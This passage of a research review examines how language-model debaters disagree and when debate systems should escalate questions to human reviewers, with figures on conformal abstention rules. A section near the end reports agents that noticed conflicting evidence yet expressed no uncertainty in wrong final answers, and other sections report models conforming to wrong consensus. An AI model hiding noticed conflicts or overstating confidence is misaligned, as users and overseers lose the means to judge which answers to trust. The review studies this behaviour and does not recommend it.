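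Shi and colleagues also tested language models that saw different parts of the same maze. Asking the models for probabilities was often no better than asking only for their next move. The probabilities became useful once the researchers corrected them for each model's usual errors.

Two models can keep disagreeing even when they have the same evidence, because they may have different priors, update badly or communicate their confidence poorly. The theorem applies only to beliefs about a single, well-defined event. Debaters who understand a question differently are estimating different events, and those who weigh harm against free speech differently may agree on every fact and still disagree on the answer.

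### How often different models disagree

Xiong and colleagues measured disagreement before their FORD debates began. Their measure, INCON, is the share of $m$ questions on which at least two of $n$ models give different answers:

$$\text{INCON} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \Phi(p_k^1, \dots, p_k^n),$$

where $p_k^i$ is model $i$'s answer to question $k$, and $\Phi$ is 1 if any two answers differ and 0 if they are all the same. Different types of model disagreed on roughly 20–30% of questions on almost all datasets. The first model's mistakes accounted for nearly half of these disagreements, so neither model was simply a worse version of the other.

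The earlier calculation of the highest score a judge could reach on PIQA, by always siding with the right debater, works for the other two-option datasets too. For ChatGPT and Davinci-003, the figures in per cent are:

| Dataset | Questions in dispute | Better model alone | Perfect choice between the two | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-CARE (causal reasoning) | 17.3 | 81.5 | 89.3 | 83.7 |
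| PIQA (physical knowledge) | 20.5 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 84.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no) | 24.6 | 71.5 | 82.7 | 71.6 |

Debate ended nearly all of these disagreements, but evidently resolved far fewer of them correctly. It achieved less than half of the possible gain on PIQA, under a third on e-CARE and almost none on StrategyQA.

Two weaker open models, LLaMA and Vicuna, still disagreed noticeably after six turns. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the models. When LLaMA debated ChatGPT, it mostly repeated that its option was more plausible without assessing ChatGPT's argument, and ChatGPT conceded in 40% of the disputes on e-CARE and 32% on PIQA. Persistent disagreement may therefore reveal only that one debater can't engage with the other's arguments.

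Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation for their error-detection tasks. They imagined a judge that chooses correctly whenever at least one of two debaters is right, and compared its mistakes with those of the better debater. If the better debater makes 20 mistakes and the other makes the same mistake on 8 of those questions, the judge makes only those 8 mistakes, a reduction of 60%. Across all their pairs of models and tasks, the reduction ranged from 18% to 77%, and it was larger when the two models came from different companies.

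These percentages are an upper limit on what a judge could gain from the disagreements. They don't show that the debaters' arguments contain enough information to approach that limit. Each question was whether a response contained an error, so there were only two possible answers. A second debater that tossed a coin would be right on about half of the first one's mistakes, and the perfect judge would then remove about 50% of the errors, even though the second debater's answers contained no useful knowledge.

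### Does supplying the missing fact help?

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave each agent in a group a fact that the others lacked. In one task, four agents have to choose between three places of safety. They all know that East Town has shelter and volunteers, that West City's hotels have supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts favour North Hill, which also has a driveway. Nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

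Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. To find out why, Li and colleagues took 18 tasks and made every agent share all its information in the first round. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%.

GPT-4.1's high score is partly built into the benchmark. For most of the tasks, the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time without them. Gemini's score doesn't have this problem. If these figures are averages over the agents, as in the benchmark's main results, then with at most four agents per group, Gemini's score also implies that at least 93% of its groups ended up agreeing unanimously on the right answer.

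This is strong evidence that a missing fact can cause a wrong answer and that supplying the fact corrects it. It is weaker evidence about persistent disagreement, because the agents in the ordinary discussions tended to agree too early, on an option that the shared facts favoured. A direct test would take groups that were still split at the round limit, give half of those groups the missing fact, and ask the other half only to reconsider.

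Premature agreement also means that a system should check for missing facts even when the agents agree. Telling the agents to share all their information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 46.7% on three of the tasks. A more specific procedure worked better, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, although nobody told the agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

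### Finding the step where reasoning diverges

When every debater has the same information, the next thing to check is the reasoning. *Where Reasoning Diverges* automates the test for a faulty step on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born:

1. The system breaks each agent's solution into an ordered list of claims.
2. If the answers differ, it finds the first claim on which the agents conflict, such as who directed the film.
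3. The agents debate only the reasoning up to that claim.
4. Another call to the model proposes a corrected claim with supporting quotations. The system accepts it only if it still addresses the original question and every quotation appears word for word in the source text.
5. The agents solve the rest of the problem again from the corrected claim.

The researchers tested this with ten models on four benchmarks, and it beat the best of the other methods in 36 of the 40 combinations. Each model's average gain was between 1.3 and 6.5 points. These averages include questions on which the agents agreed from the start, so the gain on disputed questions was probably larger. The most consistent gains came on MuSiQue, whose questions require up to four linked facts. This fits the idea that an early mistake makes the later steps wrong too.

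Finding the disputed step doesn't guarantee a right correction. On questions where the system's checks had rejected at least one proposed correction, accuracy was 56.0% with the checks and 48.4% when the system accepted every correction.

Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, asks whether the form of a disagreement can predict an error without anyone repairing it. Five copies of Qwen 3.5 27B answer separately, each with a different role, such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier. If they disagree, the model reads their reasoning and scores six features:

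- how far the majority and minority rely on the same evidence
- how much new information the minority introduces
- how strong the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides diverge at the start, in the middle or only at the conclusion

A simple statistical model combines these scores with the vote count to estimate the chance that the majority is right.

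Jiang measures performance by AUROC, the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Over four benchmarks, the vote count alone averaged 0.770 and the full set of features averaged 0.802. A single model that read all five responses, gave its own answer and stated its confidence averaged 0.791. The features helped more on close votes in MMLU, where they raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.814. On a set of school science questions, however, they did worse than the vote count (0.766 against 0.796).

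The features also cut the average gap between the estimated chance of being right and the actual accuracy from 8.4 points to 3.6.

Hesitant language may have contributed more to this improvement than the point where the reasoning diverges. On StrategyQA, removing the majority's tone as a predictor lowered AUROC by 0.023, while removing late divergence lowered it by only 0.004. The features overlap, so removing one may understate its importance. The agents never read one another's answers, so Jiang's results concern opening disagreement and may not hold for disagreement that persists over several rounds.

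### Summaries with two correct readings

Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous if it has multiple correct readings that lead to different verdicts on whether it is faithful to its source. One of their examples is a news summary in which Angela Merkel comments on Europe's future "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". If the summary means that Trump commented on climate change and that Brexit also happened, it is faithful to the article. If it means that Trump commented on both, the article doesn't support it. Two debaters who read the summary differently could therefore disagree indefinitely without either making a mistake.

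Professional linguists checked 770 summary sentences and marked 131 as ambiguous. The researchers then compared several ways of using Llama 3 70B to find these sentences. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on ambiguous sentences and its accuracy on unambiguous ones.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Ask the model 41 times and look for a nearly even split | 52.0% |
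| Give the model a list of types of ambiguity | 59.3% |
| Hold a debate and see whether every agent keeps its assigned position for three rounds | 66.1% |
| Give the model the list and the debaters' arguments | 71.4% |

Persistent disagreement was a better sign of ambiguity than variation in the model's own answers, and the arguments were a better sign still. The model scored 12 points higher when it had the arguments as well as the list, probably because they spelled out a reading it would otherwise have missed.

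Even the best method would produce many false alarms, because only 17% of the sentences were ambiguous. If it was right 71.4% of the time on both ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, only about a third of the sentences it flagged would be ambiguous. A system should therefore treat persistent disagreement as a reason to look for a second reading, which it can then test by asking about each reading separately.

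### Values, reasons and speaking order

Debaters may still disagree over values after they have settled the facts and the meaning of the question. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose identifying such disagreements by comparing agents' reasoning as well as their decisions. They tested the idea on 600 social media posts from a hate-speech dataset. They prompted five copies of one model with different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and had each copy decide whether to keep or remove each post.

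The system converts each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the embeddings to measure how similar the explanations are. Combining this similarity with the decisions gives four cases. The last column shows how much human annotators disagreed about the posts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reasoning | Decisions | Proposed response | Posts | Human disagreement |
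|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Accept the decision | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Same | Accept it and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Different | Different | Look for more context | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Pass the post to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

Wawer and Chudziak think that agents that reason similarly but decide differently probably interpret the post the same way and weigh their values differently. If their reasoning also differs, they may disagree about what the post means, so more context should help.

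The human judgments give this distinction little support. People disagreed almost as much about the posts in the third row as about those in the fourth, and most of the difference in the table is between posts the agents agreed on and posts they didn't. People also disagreed much more about the posts in the first row than about those in the second, even though the proposal treats the first as the easiest to automate. The first row has only 24 posts, so that result could be due to chance.

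Agreement for different reasons can be good evidence for a decision, because two independent arguments may support it. But the reasons may also be incompatible, as when one agent keeps a post because it is obviously satire and another keeps it because it is a sincere political opinion. At least one of them has misread the post, and their agreement could disappear once someone finds out which. Embeddings can show that two explanations differ but can't reliably detect whether they contradict each other. A simple check would be to ask each agent whether it accepts the other's reason.

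Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied values in a less artificial setting. They took 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting the ones commenters disagreed about most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated each dilemma for up to four rounds, choosing one of five verdicts on who was to blame.

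When two models answered at the same time, between 9% and 17% of debates ended without agreement, depending on the pair. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two models appealed more to empathetic dialogue. The overlap between the values the two models cited grew by 30–60% in debates that went from disagreement to consensus, compared with 6–17% in debates that stayed split.

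Shared values may produce agreement, but the causation could run the other way, since a model that adopts another's verdict may also adopt its justification. When the researchers prompted the models to emphasise empathy, all of them mentioned it more often, but the debates otherwise changed little. If differences in stated values had caused the disagreements, we would expect a larger change.

Speaking order had a much larger effect. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 replied, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement after one round. With the order reversed, only 40% did. When neither could see the other's first verdict, 66% did. The models, dilemmas and range of verdicts were the same in all three cases, so a large part of this variation can't reflect a conflict of values. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict after giving one, but it often followed Claude's verdict if it saw that first.

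A model that often changes its verdict can also keep a debate from settling. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model, and it failed to reach agreement with the three main models in 28–31% of debates, about twice as often as the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A designer who assumed that unresolved debates were the most morally contested would mistake many of these for genuine dilemmas.

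### Disagreements that a second look removes

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows how quickly initial disagreement can disappear. Seven different models judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then in a debate. Among the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the share with unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while the accuracy of the majority verdict changed by less than one percentage point.

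Shu then asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts. This alone produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. Most of the opening disagreements therefore didn't depend on information that one model had and another lacked. Random sampling probably didn't cause them either, because the models ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness. The new prompt is a more likely reason that models changed their verdicts.

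These results make every test in the opening table harder to interpret. Two debaters who agree after receiving a missing fact might have agreed after any second prompt. The researcher needs a control group that reconsiders without the fact, and should attribute only the difference in agreement between the groups to the fact.

But even fragile disagreement can be informative. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A system that uses disagreement as a warning should therefore record it before the agents read one another's answers or reconsider their own. Shu's figures may understate how useful the opening votes are, because models often failed to give a readable verdict on the most contested programs, and those programs dropped out of the comparison.

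### What does a debate add to repeated runs?

A designer can measure a model's uncertainty without a second debater by running the same agent several times. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching for documents, reading them and combining facts, and counted the different sequences of actions each agent took. Depending on the model, the agents were right 82–87% of the time when the ten runs followed at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time when they followed four or more.

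This measure compares the agents' actions, so two runs can count as inconsistent even if they reach the same answer. Some of the gap also reflects question difficulty, because agents are more likely to vary their approach and to fail on hard questions. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained for three of the models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was consistent and correct on most questions.

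Repeated runs are simpler than a debate, and the answers can't influence one another. But they can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. Models behaved consistently but gave a wrong answer on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors.

A different model is more likely to catch such mistakes. Jiang's mixed team of Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B agents disagreed less often than five copies of Qwen in different roles, but its vote count predicted errors better. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the vote count's AUROC was 0.881 for the mixed team and 0.798 for the copies. The assigned roles probably caused some of the disagreement among the copies.

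This advantage comes from using different models and doesn't require a debate, since Jiang's agents answered separately. A debate can add reasons for the disagreement. In Koupaee and colleagues' experiment, asking one model 41 times was barely better than guessing at finding ambiguous sentences, while the debaters' arguments helped considerably. A model that always reads a sentence the same way will give the same verdict however often it runs, but a debater assigned the opposite side has to look for another reading. A system could therefore collect independent answers from different models first, and hold a debate only when it's necessary to find out why they differ.

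## When should a system decline to choose an answer?

A vote or a judge can produce an answer from almost any debate, even when the debaters are nearly tied or have all made the same mistake. The system can instead leave the question open and pass it to a person, but to do this it needs a rule for identifying the questions it is likely to get wrong.

Wang and colleagues, who counted wrong agreements in *From Debate to Decision*, designed such a rule, called Conformal Social Choice. Each agent must state a probability for every possible answer, but the rule needs no access to the models' internals.

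### From probabilities to a decision

If agent $i$ gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_i(y)$, the system averages over the $N$ agents:

$$P(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(y).$$

It keeps every answer whose average reaches a certain inclusion level. What happens next depends on how many answers remain:

- One: the system acts, returning that answer without human review.
- Several: the system escalates, and a person receives the remaining answers as a list of candidates.
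- None: a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose three agents choose between A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A majority vote returns A by two to one. At an inclusion level of 0.25, both A and B remain, so the system escalates. At 0.45 it would return A, and at 0.6 no answer would remain.

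The inclusion level comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to decide how many candidates to keep. The designer runs the same debate on $n$ questions with known answers and gives question $j$ the score $s_j = 1 - P_j(y_j)$, where $y_j$ is its correct answer. A high score means that the agents gave the correct answer little support. The designer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$. The inclusion level is $1 - \hat{q}$, so the retained set for a new question $x$ is

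$$C(x) = \{\, y : P(y) \geq 1 - \hat{q} \,\}.$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$, the acceptable chance of dropping the correct answer, $y^*$. In return, the method guarantees that

$$\Pr[\,y^* \in C(x)\,] \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

For example, with 99 labelled questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions, so it has a 95% chance of being no higher than the threshold. This holds even if the agents' probabilities are poor, but the inclusion level then falls and the system keeps more answers.

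### How many wrong agreements the rule flagged

Wang and colleagues set each subject's inclusion level using half of its questions and tested the rule on the other half, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The retained set contained the correct answer 93.0–97.6% of the time, depending on the benchmark, subject and round, which is close to the 95% target.

After the last exchange, the rule flagged 480 of the 586 wrong agreements (81.9%) because more than one answer remained. It also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 correct agreements, about 1,100 questions. The table shows how much flagging varied by subject. Its last column is for a different policy, in which the system checks after every round and returns an answer as soon as only one remains.

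| Subject | Inclusion level | Average options kept, of 10 | Wrong agreements flagged | Correct agreements flagged | Resolved without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.260 | 1.01 | 11.4% | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Physics | 0.027 | 1.27 | 70.7% | 8.4% | 87.2% |
| Chemistry | 0.010 | 1.81 | 82.5% | 18.8% | 78.8% |
| Economics | 0.020 | 1.65 | 62.0% | 26.5% | 73.9% |
| Psychology | 0.017 | 2.45 | 91.2% | 43.3% | 54.1% |
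| Engineering | 0.005 | 3.84 | 88.0% | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Health | 0.008 | 4.13 | 88.1% | 69.3% | 34.2% |
| Law | 0.003 | 6.91 | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.2% |

In law, the rule hardly distinguished wrong agreements from correct ones. On about 5% of the labelled law questions, the agents gave the correct answer an average probability below 0.3%, so the rule has to keep options with almost no support. An option that gets 1% from one agent and 0% from the other two has about enough support to be kept. Whether the system escalates a law question may therefore depend on how an agent rounds its probabilities.

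In mathematics, the rule had the opposite problem and let through 31 of the 35 wrong agreements. The agents' majority answer was already right 94.2% of the time, so the rule could come close to its 95% target while keeping almost no other answers.

The rule caught 82% of the wrong agreements, partly because these are most common in law, where it escalates nearly everything. Randomly flagging as many unanimous answers in each subject as the rule did would have caught about 55%, so the probabilities also help to pick out errors within a subject.

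The answers the system returned before the last round were 90.0–96.8% correct when it stopped at the first single answer, and 67.9–94.9% correct when it stopped at the first unanimous answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their rule leaving the harder questions to people. The largest gain, 22 points in law, is also based on few cases. The system answered only 30 of the 551 law questions before the last round, and got 27 right.

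### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it does not necessarily hold for just the ones the system answers by itself. Suppose the set of answers the system keeps includes the correct one on 95 of 100 questions, and the set contains a single answer on 50 of them. If all five misses are among those 50, only 45 of the 50 answers the system returns, or 90%, are right.

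The guarantee also holds only for a round the designer chooses in advance. A system that stops as soon as a round leaves a single answer checks up to four times, and each check may drop the correct answer on 5% of questions. If each check failed on different questions, the total could reach 20%. The figures of 98.2% for mathematics and 6.2% for law come from this kind of stopping, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

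One repair would be to divide $\alpha$ by the number of rounds, which here means calibrating each round at 0.0125. Wang and colleagues' results at $\alpha = 0.01$ suggest that this would leave many questions unresolved. At 0.01, the system resolved 65.4% of mathematics questions and no law questions, and the sets for law questions kept an average of 9.2 options out of 10.

At $\alpha = 0.01$, more debate made the sets larger. In psychology, the average set grew from 6.0 options after the opening answers to 8.7 at the end. Agents become more confident as they debate, so when they are wrong, the correct answer may end up with almost no probability. A rule that must keep the correct answer 99% of the time then has to keep nearly every option. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule can miss the correct answer 5% of the time, so it can ignore most of these extreme cases, and debate usually made the sets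 smaller.

Finally, the labelled questions must resemble the new ones, and the agents must answer both under similar conditions. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that a threshold set on answers that models gave alone kept the correct answer only 74% of the time, instead of 90%, when other agents unanimously asserted a wrong one. Recalibrating restored the 90%, but only by escalating almost everything. Wang and colleagues calibrate on debates, which already include ordinary conformity, but a designer who changes the agents or the prompts needs to calibrate again.

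Even after recalibration, answer sets can contain the correct answer less often than intended. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen with Amazon's Nova Pro and recalibrated, the answer sets for physics questions contained the correct answer only 90.5–92.6% of the time. This shortfall was larger than the one they saw when they repeatedly reshuffled the questions for the original agents, and they don't explain it.

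### Simpler rules do about as well

A scalar abstention rule reduces the averages to one number and declines to answer if that number is on the wrong side of a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested three such rules. The first escalates whenever the top answer's average is below 0.95, and needs no labelled questions. The other two use either the top average or the entropy of all the averages, with a threshold tuned on labelled questions so that at least 95% of the answers the system returns on those questions are correct.

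| Rule | Wrong agreements flagged | Correct agreements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Social Choice | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top average below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top average, tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy, tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

Compared with the fixed threshold of 0.95, the conformal rule caught about 15 more errors and sent about 175 more correct answers to a person. That is nearly 12 unnecessary reviews for each extra error caught. In mathematics, the fixed threshold was clearly more useful for catching errors, because it flagged 21 of the 35 wrong agreements while also flagging about 40 correct ones.

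In chemistry, the conformal rule caught 82.5% of the wrong agreements. The tuned thresholds caught only 62–67%, but they also flagged far fewer correct agreements. In health, the entropy rule caught every wrong agreement, but it also escalated 97% of the correct ones.

On this evidence, conformal calibration isn't noticeably better than the simpler rules for deciding when to escalate, but it offers a guarantee that they lack and gives the reviewer a list of candidates.

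### Does the list help the reviewer?

Wang and colleagues' experiments had no human participants. The best evidence on whether candidate lists help people comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial that did not involve debates. In the trial, 450 people identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Some had no help, some saw a model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set of varying size.

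People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given no help or a fixed list of three, but they weren't consistently faster. On the emotions task, for example, people with conformal sets scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for those with the fixed list.

But in the trial, the conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and Conformal Social Choice never sends those questions to a person. Its reviewers would see only the larger sets, which helped less. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that raised the average set size on the emotions task from 2.49 to 2.77 options, accuracy fell to 56.9%. A law reviewer would face almost seven options out of ten.

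People also chose an answer from the conformal list 92–99% of the time, depending on the task. This is sensible if the list usually contains the right answer, but a reviewer may not look beyond a list that omits it.

A set such as {A, B} also doesn't show which answer has more support. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the best way for a person to use a conformal set is underdefined. In the opening example, the reviewer would probably also want to see the averages, 0.5 and 0.4.

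The arguments may be more useful than the list. In the DREAM experiment, crowd workers judged the unsettled passages more accurately when they had the debate record. Ban and colleagues also found that overall labelling accuracy was 95.1% when people settled the remaining disputes and 93.3% when another copy of Llama did. The difference comes from only about 25 of the 700 test passages, so it is weak evidence that people decide such cases better.

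### Other ways to leave a question open

Disagreements have different causes, so a system need not send every unresolved question to a person. If a question has two readings, like the one about Brandon's phone, the system can answer both. If the debaters weigh values differently, it can report each verdict with the priority behind it. If they lack a fact, it can look for the fact before involving anyone. It can also put a stalled question to a vote among more agents, as HCP-MAD does, before a person has to look at it.

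*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar responses for single agents. The simplest agents decline to answer when their uncertainty is high. Others try to identify whether the problem is missing knowledge, limited ability or an ambiguous question, and some learn to ask the clarifying question that should reduce their uncertainty most. Declining is safe but can make a system less helpful, while a system that asks good questions is harder to build.

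Agents can also search for evidence when they are unsure. But Zhang and colleagues note that most methods for doing this cover only whether to use a tool, not what to do if its results are uncertain or wrong. Agents in a debate could therefore also disagree about the search results.

Agents often fail to report conflicts they have noticed. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave single agents questions on which the underlying model confidently held a wrong belief. The agents could search the web, where they might find evidence against that belief. A judge model read each agent's working for signs that it had noticed a conflict, then separately checked whether the final answer expressed any uncertainty.

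Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was very good at noticing conflicts on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 90 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Yet it expressed no uncertainty in any of its roughly 50 wrong final answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks may encourage this because they can reward an uncertain guess but not "I don't know".

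They then added an instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, whose questions draw on many documents, the results were:

| Agent's model | Wrong answers that admitted uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% |

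The agents can evidently report uncertainty when prompted to, though often with some loss of accuracy. But Sun and colleagues counted these reports only among wrong answers, so an agent that added a warning to every answer would score 100%, even though users couldn't use the warnings to tell which answers were wrong. We would also need the rate among correct answers, which Wang and colleagues included in their comparison.

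A debate system has an advantage here because a program can read the agents' answers and report a split without relying on an agent to mention it.

### The cost of escalating too often

Escalating a question to a person takes up their time and delays the answer. The reviewer can also mistakenly replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the model alone scored higher than people who had its help on two of the three tasks. On the emotions task, the model scored 67.2%, compared with 59.1% for the people it helped.

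A simple calculation shows when escalation is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that the system's answer is right, $h$ the chance that the reviewer's is right, $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c_r$ the cost of a review. The system should escalate if

$$(h - p)\,c_e > c_r.$$

If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a review and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the system should escalate whenever its own chance of being right is below 85%. If the reviewer is no more accurate than the system, escalating never lowers the expected cost. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 by habit ignores both the costs and the reviewer's accuracy.

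This makes the law results look more reasonable. The agents' unanimous law answers were right only 68% of the time, so a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would improve on them by 22 percentage points. For every wrong agreement the rule flagged, reviewers would also see about 2.1 correct ones, slightly fewer than the average of 2.3 over all subjects. Health had the worst ratio, at 3.9. If the reviews cost too much, the designer can raise $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.10$, the system resolved 20.9% of law questions instead of 6.2%.

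A better signal for when to escalate can greatly reduce the work left to people. Ban and colleagues compared DREAM with LARA, an earlier method that sends a single model's least confident labels to people. The table shows the accuracy of the labels that each system assigned without human help.

| Method | Share sent to people | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| LARA | 3.5% | 82.1% |
| LARA | 12.5% | 83.9% |
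| LARA | 25.0% | 87.8% |
| LARA | 50.0% | 96.3% |
| DREAM | 3.5% | 95.2% |

LARA matched DREAM only when it sent about half of the cases to people. On DREAM's full set of passages, the human labels cost about $506, or 12 cents each. At that rate, sending half of the passages to people would have cost roughly $7,300.

DREAM's rule of sending a question to a person whenever the agents still disagree would have worked badly in Wang and colleagues' debates. It would have sent 138 of the 4,158 questions (3.3%), almost the same share as in DREAM, but the agents agreed on a wrong answer in 14.6% of the rest. DREAM's agents start from opposite stances and choose between only two labels, which may make their agreement more reliable. Before relying on disagreement alone to trigger a review, a designer should therefore check on labelled questions how often the agents are wrong when they agree.
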